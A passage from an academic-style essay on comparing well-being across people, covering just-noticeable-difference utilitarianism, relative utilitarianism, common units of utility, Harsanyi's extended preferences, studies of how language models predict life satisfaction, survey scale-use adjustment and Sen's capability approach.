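We still need a reason to add the steps up. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive the addition from a condition they call Consistency, which covers changes that affect only one person's goods. Society should prefer such a change if that person prefers it, and should be indifferent if that person can't notice it. They assume that society has its own utility function *u*₀ and threshold δ₀.

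If we raise Ann's utility by exactly her threshold, she is on the verge of noticing. Consistency requires society to be on the verge of noticing too, so *u*₀ must rise by exactly δ₀. The same is true of one step for Ben, wherever the two of them start. Ten steps up for Ann therefore add 10δ₀, and three steps down for Ben subtract 3δ₀. In general,

*u*₀ = *c* + δ₀ × (*u*₁/δ₁ + *u*₂/δ₂ + … + *uₙ*/δₙ),

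where *c* is a constant. The formula is exact for outcomes that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person. It gives more weight to people with smaller thresholds.

Most of this result comes from the requirement that society ignore what the affected person can't notice. Without it, society could give Ann's steps twice the weight of Ben's, or combine their utilities other than by adding. Requiring society to be exactly as sensitive to each person's life as that person is makes their steps equal. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that this is an implicit comparison and sum it up as "one person, one jnd". Choices can reveal the thresholds, but treating them as equal across people is still an ethical premise of the kind Robbins described.

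Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had already reached the same sum from a premise about majorities. Ng counts a change as an improvement if at least half the population noticeably prefer it and nobody noticeably objects. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* sets out the argument informally, and it works with as few as four people. Suppose Ann and Cara each gain a step that is just too small to notice, while Ben and Dev each lose one. Slightly larger gains would make this an improvement and slightly larger losses would make it a deterioration, so it must leave social welfare unchanged. Next, Ann and Dev each gain a step while Ben and Cara each lose one, which again leaves social welfare unchanged. Cara and Dev are now back where they started, while Ann is two steps up and Ben is two steps down, so a step for Ann must be worth the same as a step for Ben.

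Argenziano and Gilboa object that with two people, Ng's premise would justify taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will, which they think involves a kind of deception. In a 2024 reply, Ng argues that adding up steps favours such transfers whichever premise we start from. Ng also qualifies Argenziano and Gilboa's claim that consumer choices alone provide enough information to compare people. The claim holds in principle if people care only about their own goods, but shopping data are usually too coarse to reveal thresholds, so researchers would need experiments.

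Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a just-noticeable difference, at which a person chooses the better option 75 per cent of the time, is a difference in reward of about 1.1, so it is nearly the same unit as RLHF's. In those experiments, Ann's gains would therefore count for less if she were tired, as they would in RLHF.

### Does noticing more mean gaining more?

The unit often supports judgements that most people already make. In Argenziano and Gilboa's examples, a disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres between the car and the door, while another driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the reserved space. A starving person notices 10 cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one more dollar. Counting noticeable steps therefore supports progressive taxation without also assuming how rich and poor people compare.

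Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case where the result seems unfair. Two people share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many differences between them and a novice notices hardly any, so counting steps gives the excellent bottle to the connoisseur, who may have acquired that taste by being rich enough to buy good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn. In their two-period model, it can be worth giving the novice some good wine now so that both people can appreciate it later.

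This reply covers only tastes that people can acquire. If Ben has permanently lost his sense of smell, the connoisseur should still get all the good wine. That may be acceptable for wine, but a similar result is harder to accept for pain. Suppose Ann can distinguish thirty levels of pain between comfort and the worst she has felt, and Ben can distinguish only three. One dose of painkiller would take either of them from their worst pain to comfort. If we count steps, Ann gets the dose by thirty to three. But Ben's worst pain may be as bad as Ann's, in which case each of his steps is ten times as large as hers.

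The number of steps measures how finely a person's feelings are divided, not how intense they can become. The two may be related. An animal that faces more complicated choices needs more levels of pain to rank its problems, and evolution could add levels either by making the worst pain worse or by dividing the existing range more finely. Without knowing which happened, we can't infer that an animal or a person with more levels of feeling has more to gain.

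Edgeworth thought that capacities for pleasure differed, and Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, explains that Edgeworth tied a being's capacity to its place in the evolutionary order. Edgeworth concluded that people with a greater capacity should get more of the means of pleasure, as in the Brahmin's argument, but with evolution in place of caste. He thought the capacity for work generally rose with the capacity for pleasure, so the same people should also do more of the work. In a famine, he recommended nearly equal shares even among people with unequal capacities, because he assumed that having nothing at all is infinitely painful.

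### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism instead uses the distance between a person's worst and best options as its unit. It applies the zero-one rule that Hausman discussed and adds up the results. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a simpler derivation that stays closer to Arrow's conditions.

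The moral argument for the rule is that giving everyone the same range treats them with equal respect. Everyone has the same maximum influence, as with one vote each, and nobody gets more influence by having grander desires. With only two options, the rule is a majority vote, because everyone who isn't indifferent has exactly 1 at stake. The vote on the quiet room is therefore tied, regardless of why Ann needs the room.

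Peitler and Schlag discuss a case, which they credit to Pearce, where scaling utilities leads to a very bad choice. Under option *x*, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the fifth child is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys each. If we scale each child's utility over these two options, *x* wins by four to one.

To avoid this, Peitler and Schlag consider scaling utility over all possible outcomes, including those not currently on offer, such as one of the other four children dying instead. Suppose one extra toy is worth a thousandth of the difference in utility between dying and living with 1,001 toys. The four children then lose only 0.004 between them under *y*, while the fifth gains 0.999, so *y* has a much higher total.

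Adding options can also change the result for no good reason. Suppose Ann values C over B by 10, and Ben values B over C by 6, each in their own units. With only these two options, each has 1 at stake, so the result is a tie. Now add option D, which Ann values 90 less than B and Ben values the same as C.

| Option | Ann's own numbers | Ann, rescaled | Ben's own numbers | Ben, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
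| B | 90 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 1.9 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now wins. Both of them prefer B to D, and neither has changed their preference between B and C, but adding D has reduced Ann's stake in that choice from 1 to 0.1.

The deaths of the other children affected the toys in the same way, by making a small difference look small next to a disaster. That comparison was fair because every child's scale included a disaster, whereas here only Ann's does. If we also add an option that Ben places 90 below C and Ann considers equal to B, Ben's stake falls to about 0.06 and C wins. The result therefore depends on which disasters somebody thought to list. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could choose the reference set freely could justify almost any decision. Scaling over all possible options avoids this only if people can agree on what is possible.

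Arrow called rescaling everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding or removing an option like D can change the result. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) propose measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Ann and Ben both prefer B to D, so D isn't on the frontier and the tie returns. Gonczarowski and Segev use the resulting unit to measure how far a method falls short of the best outcome. For example, one method has people choose objects one after another in a random order, and no other method that uses only rankings and rewards honesty can reduce its worst-case loss by more than 28 per cent.

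But if Ben liked D 0.1 more than B, D would be on the frontier, because it would be his favourite option. Ann's stake in the choice between B and C would fall to 0.1 again, and B would win by about 1.88 to 1. Measuring ranges over the frontier excludes options that everyone would reject, but it can still include an option that is terrible for Ann if Ben likes it slightly more than B.

Equal ranges also give people a reason to lie. In the original example with D, Ann can claim that D is no worse than B, which gives her 1 for C and 0 for both B and D, and removes B's lead. More generally, people can help a middling option win by rating it as high as their favourite, or help it lose by rating it as low as their least favourite. If everyone does this, the reports contain little information about how strong people's preferences are.

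Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 for normalising the variance instead, by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation. If someone exaggerates by reporting middling options as among the best or worst, their standard deviation rises, and dividing by it shrinks their other differences in utility. The standard deviation weights each option by its probability, and the method discourages lying only if everyone agrees on those probabilities.

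D still matters under this method. If B, C and D are equally likely, the choice between B and C is worth 0.22 to Ann and 2.12 to Ben. If D has a 1 per cent probability and B and C are equally likely, the choice is worth 0.94 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Without D, it would be worth 2 to each of them.

Equal ranges rule out what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster. This is a being who gains so much more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up that maximising total utility would mean giving it everything. If everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, the monster can never have more than 1 at stake. But the same limit applies to a patient in agony who actually has far more at stake than anyone else.

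A person with a fixation can still win some contests under the limit, but his other interests then count for little. Suppose Dan badly wants a window desk. His utility is 1 if he gets it, 0.1 if he doesn't and 0.05 if he loses his job. Ben's utility is 1 with the desk and 0.8 without it. Giving Dan the desk produces a total of 1.8, against 1.1 for giving it to Ben, so Dan gets it. Now suppose there is no window desk, and Ben finds Dan so irritating that his utility would rise to 0.9 if Dan left. Keeping Dan produces 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, while sacking him produces 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. Sacking him gives the higher total because the fixation takes up so much of Dan's scale that keeping his job adds only 0.05.

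### A shared measuring rod

To supply the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa found missing, Caradonna and Raines start with quasilinear utility, in which one good adds to everyone's utility at a constant rate. If the good is money, a person's utility is their amount of money plus the value of everything else in pounds. Suppose the quiet room is worth £12 to Ann and £20 to Ben. Another pound always adds 1 to each person's utility, so we can say that Ben gains 8 more from the room than Ann does. The drawback is that a pound counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

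The common good doesn't have to be money, or even something physical. It can be any way of changing an outcome by an amount *t*, written φₜ, as long as adding 2 units and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable if one such good raises everybody's utility by the same amount:

*uᵢ*(φₜ(*x*)) = *uᵢ*(*x*) + *t*, for every person *i* and every outcome *x* to which the amount can be added.

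A good can serve as a common unit of utility only if everyone wants more of it and adding the same amount to two outcomes never reverses anyone's preference between them. For some preferences, adding one unit could mean multiplying everything people consume by about 2.7.

A common unit doesn't always exist. If the assistant can only shift the chance of getting the room between Ann and Ben, nothing it does benefits both, so no good meets the first condition. If the room might also stay empty, one unit could be an increase of 1 percentage point in each person's chance of getting it, which lowers the chance that it stays empty by 2 points. By definition, this raises their utilities equally, so the room is worth the same to both and the result is a tie. But another valid unit is an increase of 2 points for Ann and 1 for Ben. Then 2 points for Ann are worth the same as 1 for Ben, so the room is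 worth twice as much to Ben and he gets it.

The choice of a common unit largely determines how a planner must combine people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons in that unit, treats people alike and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities. They then show that three well-known rules for choosing among lotteries differ only in the units they use. Their proof assumes that the prizes are sums of money and that everyone prefers more money to less.

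If one unit moves a fixed amount of probability from the lowest prize to the highest, adding up utilities gives relative utilitarianism. If it moves probability between prizes in other ways, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prizes. If one unit instead increases everyone's advantage over the lowest prize by the same proportion, utilities are logarithms of that advantage. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, so the planner maximises Nash's product. In a large and varied enough group, only these rules and mixtures of them are possible.

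This partly answers the criticism that Harsanyi's adding up of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is arbitrary, because most other ways of representing the same preferences have no common unit. It doesn't answer Sen and Weymark's question of whether those utilities measure welfare, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that they do. A common unit lets a planner consistently treat people's numbers as if they were on one scale, but two people who each gain one unit may not benefit equally.

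The requirement still has practical consequences. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. Two households each have an income of 1 and spend 20 and 50 per cent of it respectively on the first good. A third has an income of 2 and spends 80 per cent on the first good. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income that would make it equally well off at some fixed prices. Taxing the first good lowers the sum of these incomes by 1.55, while taxing the second lowers it by only 1.31, so this measure favours taxing the second. The incomes are all in money, but no common good measures all three utilities in the sense Caradonna and Raines require.

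The households' preferences do allow a common unit, which is an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes. In that unit, taxing the first good does less harm, with a loss of 0.65 against 0.88. The richest household buys most of the first good, and its losses count for more when measured in money. The proportional unit removes this extra weight because it treats losing a tenth of one's consumption as equally bad for rich and poor, which many people would also dispute.

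### One gamble in six units

Suppose the assistant can either get Ann and Ben a £10 voucher each or enter them in a draw in which both win £100 or both win nothing. Set each person's utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for £100. The voucher is worth 0.8 to Ann, who is cautious, so she would prefer the draw only if the chance of winning was above 80 per cent. It is worth 0.1 to Ben, who would prefer the draw at any chance above 10 per cent. Suppose also that the smallest change Ann can notice in the chance of winning £100 is 10 percentage points, and the smallest Ben can notice is 2. The table shows when an assistant that adds up their utilities would enter them in the draw.

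| What counts as the same amount for Ann and Ben | Enters if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Moving a given probability from nothing to £10 | 18% |
| One just-noticeable difference | 22% |
| The same proportional gain over nothing (Nash's product) | 28% |
| The range from nothing to £100 (relative utilitarianism) | 45% |
| One standard deviation, with the three prizes equally likely | 46% |
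| Moving a given probability from £10 to £100 | 67% |

We can calculate all six units from Ann's and Ben's choices, and all are consistent with the same preferences. But if the chance of winning is 35 per cent, the draw is better on three of the units and the vouchers are better on the other three. Someone who prefers equal ranges to noticeable differences has to argue that people should have equal influence, rather than that Ann's smallest noticeable gain matters as much as Ben's.

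Sen's idea of partial comparability suggests avoiding the choice by acting only when all the units lead to the same decision. The assistant would then take the vouchers if the chance of winning was below 18 per cent and enter the draw if it was above 67 per cent. But other units are possible. A good that moves probability among all three prizes could benefit Ann a lot and Ben only slightly. Since one unit of it counts as an equal gain for both, Ben's other gains and losses become very large in comparison, and the assistant enters the draw when the chance of winning is little more than his 10 per cent. A good that barely benefits Ann pushes the threshold up towards her 80 per cent.

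An assistant that respected every common unit could therefore decide only when Ann and Ben already agreed. To narrow the range of units, its designer needs a reason beyond their preferences for excluding some. For example, Ann might have no money for lunch today. That could explain why the voucher is worth 0.8 to her, but nobody could infer it from the 0.8 alone.

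## Can imagining another person's life settle the comparison, and can a language model do it?

Someone who knows that Ann has no money for lunch can imagine being her as well as study her choices. In the 1950s John Harsanyi, whose impartial judge has to compare whole lives, proposed comparing people's welfare this way. His theory uses extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation, with that person's tastes, and being another person in another situation, with theirs.

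Suppose we ask Cara to rank being Ann with the quiet room, being Ann without it, being Ben with it and being Ben without it. When she imagines being Ben, she has to take on his tastes, even if she would never spend a morning reading the news herself. She ranks being Ann with the room first and being Ann without it last, so we assign these utilities of 1 and 0. We use lotteries to find the other two utilities. If being Ben with the room seems to Cara exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of being Ann with the room and a 30 per cent chance of being Ann without it, its utility is 0.7. If the matching chance for being Ben without the room is 40 per cent, its utility is 0.4.

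Cara's numbers contain both kinds of comparison. Without the room, Ben is better off than Ann, by 0.4 to 0. The room raises Ann's welfare by 1 and Ben's by 0.3. Ben's gain is 0.6 on his own scale, so the assistant should multiply his numbers by 1/2. That is below 5/3, so Ann gets the room. If everyone shared Cara's extended preferences, one scale would cover everybody.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that Cara can prefer being Ben even though she knows she can't be him. People often prefer things they can't bring about, as when someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be well. They also compare Cara's preference to beliefs about which person in the world one is. The philosopher John Perry described knowing that some shopper was spilling sugar in a supermarket, but straightening the sack in his own cart only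 when he realised that he was that shopper. Preferences can also be about which person one is, so Cara doesn't have to make sense of a world in which she and Ben are the same person.

### Harsanyi's psychological laws

People seem to have different extended preferences. One person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure than a quiet life and a taste for quiet, and another prefers the reverse. Harsanyi thought such disagreements arise because the lives are not fully described. He argued that the same psychological laws link everyone's preferences to their causes, such as genes and upbringing, so if we add those causes to the description of each life, both people will rank the lives in the same way.

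The philosopher John Broome objected that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In his example, Olga values understanding more than money and would rather be an academic than a banker. Neil has the opposite values. We can describe both lives in full, including the upbringing that would give someone a taste for each. Olga still prefers the academic's life, because her upbringing gave her values by which a banker's life isn't worth much, even if the banker enjoys it. Neil's upbringing had the opposite effect on him. The same laws can explain both preferences even though the preferences differ.

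A fuller description removes disagreements that come from ignorance. If Cara ranked Ben's life low because she didn't know he had friends in the office, telling her about them would help. But two people can imagine the same life equally well and still react to it differently.

### Olga, Neil and the circle

If people's extended preferences differ, we have to combine them into a single ranking of who is better off, which brings back problems like Arrow's. Greaves and Lederman set those problems aside and raise another for anyone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfied preferences and hopes to use extended preferences to compare it between people.

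A choice between two plans can illustrate their argument. Plan A gives Olga and Neil the careers they want. Plan B swaps the careers but gives each of them five more years of healthy life.

| | Olga | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Academic | Banker |
| Plan B | Banker, five more years | Academic, five more years |

Each prefers plan A for themselves, because the career matters more to them than the extra years. If welfare is preference satisfaction, each is better off under plan A. Now suppose that when they compare lives across people, both think five more years would outweigh the frustration of an unwanted career. They then agree that it is better to be Neil under plan B than Olga under plan A, since both are academics and Neil lives longer. They also agree that it is better to be Olga under plan B than Neil under plan A, since both are bankers and Olga lives longer.

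If we respect all four judgements, the ranking from best off to worst off is Olga under plan A, Olga under plan B, Neil under plan A, Neil under plan B, and then Olga under plan A again. The ranking goes in a circle, like the friends' votes on Indian, Thai and pizza, but here everyone whose opinion seemed to count agreed at each step.

The circle arises because Olga disagrees with Neil about Neil's own life. She would rather be Neil as an academic, even with a banker's tastes, than Neil as a banker. Harsanyi ruled this out by requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of their own possible lives. He compared this requirement to the principle that consumers know their own interests. But respecting people's choices doesn't require sharing their preferences. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Quinn can believe that Petra should choose her own dinner and still prefer to eat fish if he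 were Petra, with her tastes. If the theory lets such disagreements affect the result, it can count Neil as better off in a career he doesn't want, and it is then no longer a preference theory of his welfare.

One could instead require that a rational and fully informed person never prefers a worse life to a better one. If Olga and Neil can both be rational and fully informed and still disagree about whose life is better, then neither life can be better. This may be acceptable when comparing an academic and a banker. But in a country of millions, someone will disagree with almost any comparison. If even one rational person thinks education is bad for people, for example, we can no longer say that someone with more education is better off than someone with less, even if their lives are otherwise the same.

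A stricter requirement, that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, would restore Harsanyi's single scale, but this theory is supposed to derive those facts from rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about arithmetic. Olga's rational preferences would also depend on who else existed, since they would have to agree with those people's preferences.

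Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences make sense but can't be what makes one person better off than another. They suggest that preference theorists either compare positions within each person's ranking, as Hausman did, or accept that some people simply want things more than others do, as when one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. Neither suggestion gives us a way to check Cara's numbers.

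### Sympathy and rough comparisons

The legal scholar Matthew Adler revised Harsanyi's theory so that Cara doesn't have to want to be anyone else. In his version, she cares about Ann and Ben each for their own sake and judges which has the better life. Greaves and Lederman object that her judgment is a belief about welfare, so it can't be what welfare consists in. A person isn't well off just because others think so, though being cool may consist only in being thought cool.

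That is a serious objection if welfare is preference satisfaction. It matters much less if welfare is pleasure, or includes things like health and friendship, because Cara's judgement can then be right or wrong about something other than preferences. Her sympathy is useful evidence, as a doctor's impression of a patient's pain is. But if Cara and Dev disagree after equally careful thought, we need some other way to find out who is right.

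We may not need precise comparisons. Pivato (2010) proposes a ranking that leaves many pairs of people unranked in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. If Zara is healthy and safe and Juan is in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any reasonable theory. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer to which of them is better off. Pivato argues that the clear cases are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief.

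Pivato also points out that people already make such comparisons within their own lives. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than they do now, although their tastes and personality have changed a lot since. People choosing whether to have therapy or get an education compare future selves who would want different things. If people can do this, Pivato argues, they can probably also compare themselves with other people who are not too different. A chain of these comparisons could then connect Ann to Ben through people who each differ only slightly from the next. Two chains might give different answers, so Pivato has to require that they are consistent.

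The comparison with one's own past is encouraging but limited, because nobody has been both Ann and Ben. An adult who remembers being a teenager has at least had both experiences, although memory can be wrong. Rough comparisons also need some limit on whose judgements count. If one eccentric judge can block any comparison, almost none remain, as happened when the assistant had to respect every possible common unit.

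### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Language models have been trained on a huge number of descriptions of people's lives, including novels, diaries, obituaries and complaints about work. An assistant built on one could answer the questions we put to Cara for thousands of people a day. Experiments can partly settle whether its answers would be any good, and researchers have begun to test how well models predict what people say about their own lives.

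*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on World Values Survey data from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. Two were small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and the others were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each model a profile of each person, including income, health, education, religion and how free the person felt, and asked it to predict that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They compared the models' predictions with people's actual answers and with the predictions of an ordinary regression, which they fitted to 80 per cent of the sample and tested on the rest.

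The regression was wrong by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by 1.57 to 1.80. The largest gap between the regression and a language model, 0.43 points, is about as big as the usual effect of losing a job or getting married. The regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the same survey, and the language models weren't. None of the four language models was among the most capable of its time, so current ones may do better.

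The pattern of the errors matters more for comparing people. All four models did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or below, often the people a system serving many users should be most careful about. The models gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to feeling free. They also made countries look too similar. After the researchers adjusted for personal circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but most of the models' predictions stayed within half a point of that level. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than the models predicted, while Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans were less satisfied.

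Income makes a bigger difference to satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere. An assistant that relied on them to divide money between a user in a poor country and one in a rich country would therefore underestimate the first user's gain and overestimate the second's.

In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (2025), the same team tried to correct some of these errors by telling Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan countries than elsewhere. Claude's predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe improved but remained too high, and its predictions for countries the researchers hadn't mentioned also changed.

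They also gave the models invented research papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. When a phrase fell between these two, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles, three of the models predicted a level of satisfaction in between. The researchers see this as evidence that the models rely on similar wording without understanding the concepts. But a person who believed the papers might well make the same predictions, so the errors about real countries are better evidence of a problem.

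### Choosing between life stories

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) came closer to Harsanyi's question. They wrote 28 life stories, each describing a person's work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. They varied details such as income and age at death, then showed people pairs of stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, chose between the same pairs. The human results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

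Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered at once (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68 per cent when it reasoned first (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicts a random American's choice better than another American's choice does.

This doesn't require the model to know anything about the individual. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one life, 20 per cent prefer the other, and nobody makes mistakes. Two random people agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks the more popular life agrees with 80 per cent of people. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that opinion splits about 80 to 20 on average once they remove random variation, and that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's choice in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. People's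 choices also vary more than the model's from one occasion to the next. When asked again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74 per cent of the time.

The model's answers also implied trade-offs fairly close to those people make. When it answered at once, the amount of income its answers traded for a longer life or an easier job was within 50 per cent of the human figure. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but its trade-offs were further off, by 50 to 150 per cent.

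GPT-5.4 did not predict respondents' choices meaningfully better when it was given their age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when it was also given their attitudes to things like risk, money and hard work. This result is a problem for anyone who wants the model to imagine being Ben, because imagining Ben's life means using what is distinctive about him. The human task also differed from Harsanyi's, because respondents said which life they wanted for themselves and were not told to take on the tastes of the person in the story.

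A model that predicts these choices well has learned something useful about what most Americans consider a good life. It could help Cara notice that a long illness matters more than she had assumed. But predicting how people rank lives doesn't show that the ranking measures how well those lives go.

### Does a 7 mean the same to everyone?

Even perfect predictions of life satisfaction might also not be comparable between people, because one person's "6 out of 10" may not mean the same as another's. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this as one of the main doubts about survey scales. If Ann's 7 and Ben's 8 describe equally good lives, a model that predicts both answers exactly will still wrongly rank Ben's life higher.

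In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues measured such differences with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, things like how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was and how good someone's memory was, based on a short description. If Ben rates the same circles higher than Ann does, he probably uses higher numbers in general.

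People's answers differed in two ways. Some people gave higher numbers throughout, and some spread their answers over more of the scale. Leaving out random error, the researchers describe a person's rating as

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (average person's rating − 60),

where the average person's rating is what respondents would give on average for the same thing. The shift had a standard deviation of 7.87 points, and the stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95 per cent of people.

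Suppose Ann's stretch is 0.4, Ben's is 1.6 and neither has a shift. Both of their lives improve from what the average person would rate 70 to what that person would rate 80. Ann's rating rises from 64 to 68, and Ben's rises from 76 to 92. An assistant that added up reported gains would count Ben's as four times as large as Ann's, although the average person would rate the two improvements the same. A language model trained to predict Ann's and Ben's ratings would learn to make the same mistake.

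The model couldn't easily correct for this from a personal profile. Age, income, education and the other characteristics that Benjamin and colleagues recorded explained only 7 per cent of the variation in shift and 14 per cent of the variation in stretch. Calibration questions work better. Adjusting for scale use and random error cut the measured variance in well-being by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality came from how people answered. The adjustment barely changed how life satisfaction varied with people's characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. It also brought people's ratings of their own height closer to their height in ordinary units, which is a good sign that it corrects a real difference in how people use numbers.

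The method assumes that people rate their own lives in much the same way as they rate grey circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that such general habits account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use, so adjusting for them leaves some differences. Descriptions of people's lives are closer to the subject than circles are, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own circumstances and so rate different lives.

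We can use calibration to find what number the average respondent would give to Ben's situation, but not whether two people with the same adjusted number feel the same. It therefore doesn't fully answer Robbins's claim that no test could compare their satisfaction. It also doesn't correct for people who have got used to hardship and sincerely report being satisfied.

Even if everyone used the scale identically, a point might not be worth the same everywhere on it. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the UK to choose between certain and risky outcomes, ranging from a life with a job they loved to one of illness and loneliness. Most were cautious, as if a point near the bottom of the scale mattered more than one near the top, and they were more cautious when choosing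 for society than for themselves. Adding up life satisfaction would ignore this. But caution about risk may not measure how much each point adds to a person's welfare, as in Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi.

### Whose extended preferences would a model express?

If Olga and Neil disagree about which of them is better off and ask the same assistant, it can't agree with both. The life-stories study suggests it would tend to give the answer most Americans would. If 80 per cent of people prefer one life, a model that follows the majority chooses that life every time, and the other 20 per cent have no influence on its answer. This consistency could lead people to mistake a common opinion about the comparison for a settled fact.

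Developers could try to correct a model with more human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends combining a model's simulated answers with real people's answers and adjusting statistically for the differences. Under explicit assumptions, this gives valid and more precise estimates of causal effects, at a lower cost than using human participants alone. It could make a model's predictions more accurate for Ethiopians, for example. But however accurate the predictions were, someone would still have to decide whether an Ethiopian's view of an American's life should count as much as the American's own.

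A designer could also use the model to estimate how much people disagree, and have the assistant act on a comparison only when nearly everyone accepts it. Most people would probably agree that missing lunch is worse for Ann than missing the newspaper is for Ben, whatever they think of either life as a whole. The designer would have to choose how much disagreement to tolerate. A threshold of 95 per cent agreement would let the assistant ignore an eccentric who thinks education is harmful, but also a minority of 4 per cent who know from experience what a disability is like.

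## How do capabilities and functionings compare people?

The methods discussed so far are meant to measure how much Ann and Ben want something, or how good their lives seem to them. Amartya Sen proposed instead comparing what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat enough, get around or take part in public life. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), he assumed for the sake of argument that we can compare people's utility, and asked whether we should.

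### A disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard"

Suppose Ann has a disability and gets half as much utility as Ben from the same income, and we have £100 to divide between them. Let Ben's utility be the square root of his income in pounds, and Ann's half the square root of hers. An extra pound is worth less to each of them as their income rises.

| Aim | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| The highest total utility | £20 | £80 |
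| The highest utility for whoever has least | £80 | £20 |
| The highest income for whoever has least | £50 | £50 |

A utilitarian gives Ben £80, because at that point an extra pound would add the same utility for either of them. This leaves Ann worse off in two ways, since she gets less from each pound and has fewer pounds. The arithmetic is the same as the Brahmin's, but here the difference in capacity is real.

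Sen did not claim that disabled people always gain less from money. If Ann's first pounds pay for a wheelchair, she may gain far more from them than Ben would, and a utilitarian would favour her. But this isn't guaranteed. We could also double Ann's numbers because we think her needs are more urgent, but they would then be based on what we already believe she should get, so we couldn't use them to decide what she should get.

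The second rule gives Ann £80, but only because she gets less utility than Ben. Sen imagines a disabled person who is as content as anyone else, perhaps because of a cheerful temperament, modest hopes or a belief in reward after death. If Ann were like this, the second rule wouldn't give her extra money either, even though she still couldn't climb the stairs.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, extended the argument to people who have adjusted to hardship. Someone who has been poor or mistreated for years may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, because wanting it only brings disappointment. Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. If we measure how far such a person's desires are satisfied, we will overestimate how well their life is going. Sen thought the problem with comparing desires was "not impossibility, but distortion", and that Robbins had misidentified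 it. An assistant that learns from people's requests would likewise overestimate how well Ann's life is going if she had given up asking for rooms on the upper floors.

Contentment can also come from wisdom, and an outsider may not be able to tell the difference. Sen's standard is what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection", which is hard to find out from a survey. But Ann can be as happy as Ben and still be unable to reach the meeting, so the case for a lift doesn't depend on proving that she is secretly unhappy or that her life is worse than his overall. Sen counts happiness as only one of the things that make a life go well.

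### Why equal goods are not enough

The third rule in the table follows John Rawls, who compared people by what he called primary goods. These are things every rational person is presumed to want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls's approach ignores how satisfied people are. One advantage is that someone who needs champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with beer and a sandwich gets no extra income, because Rawls holds people responsible for their own aims.

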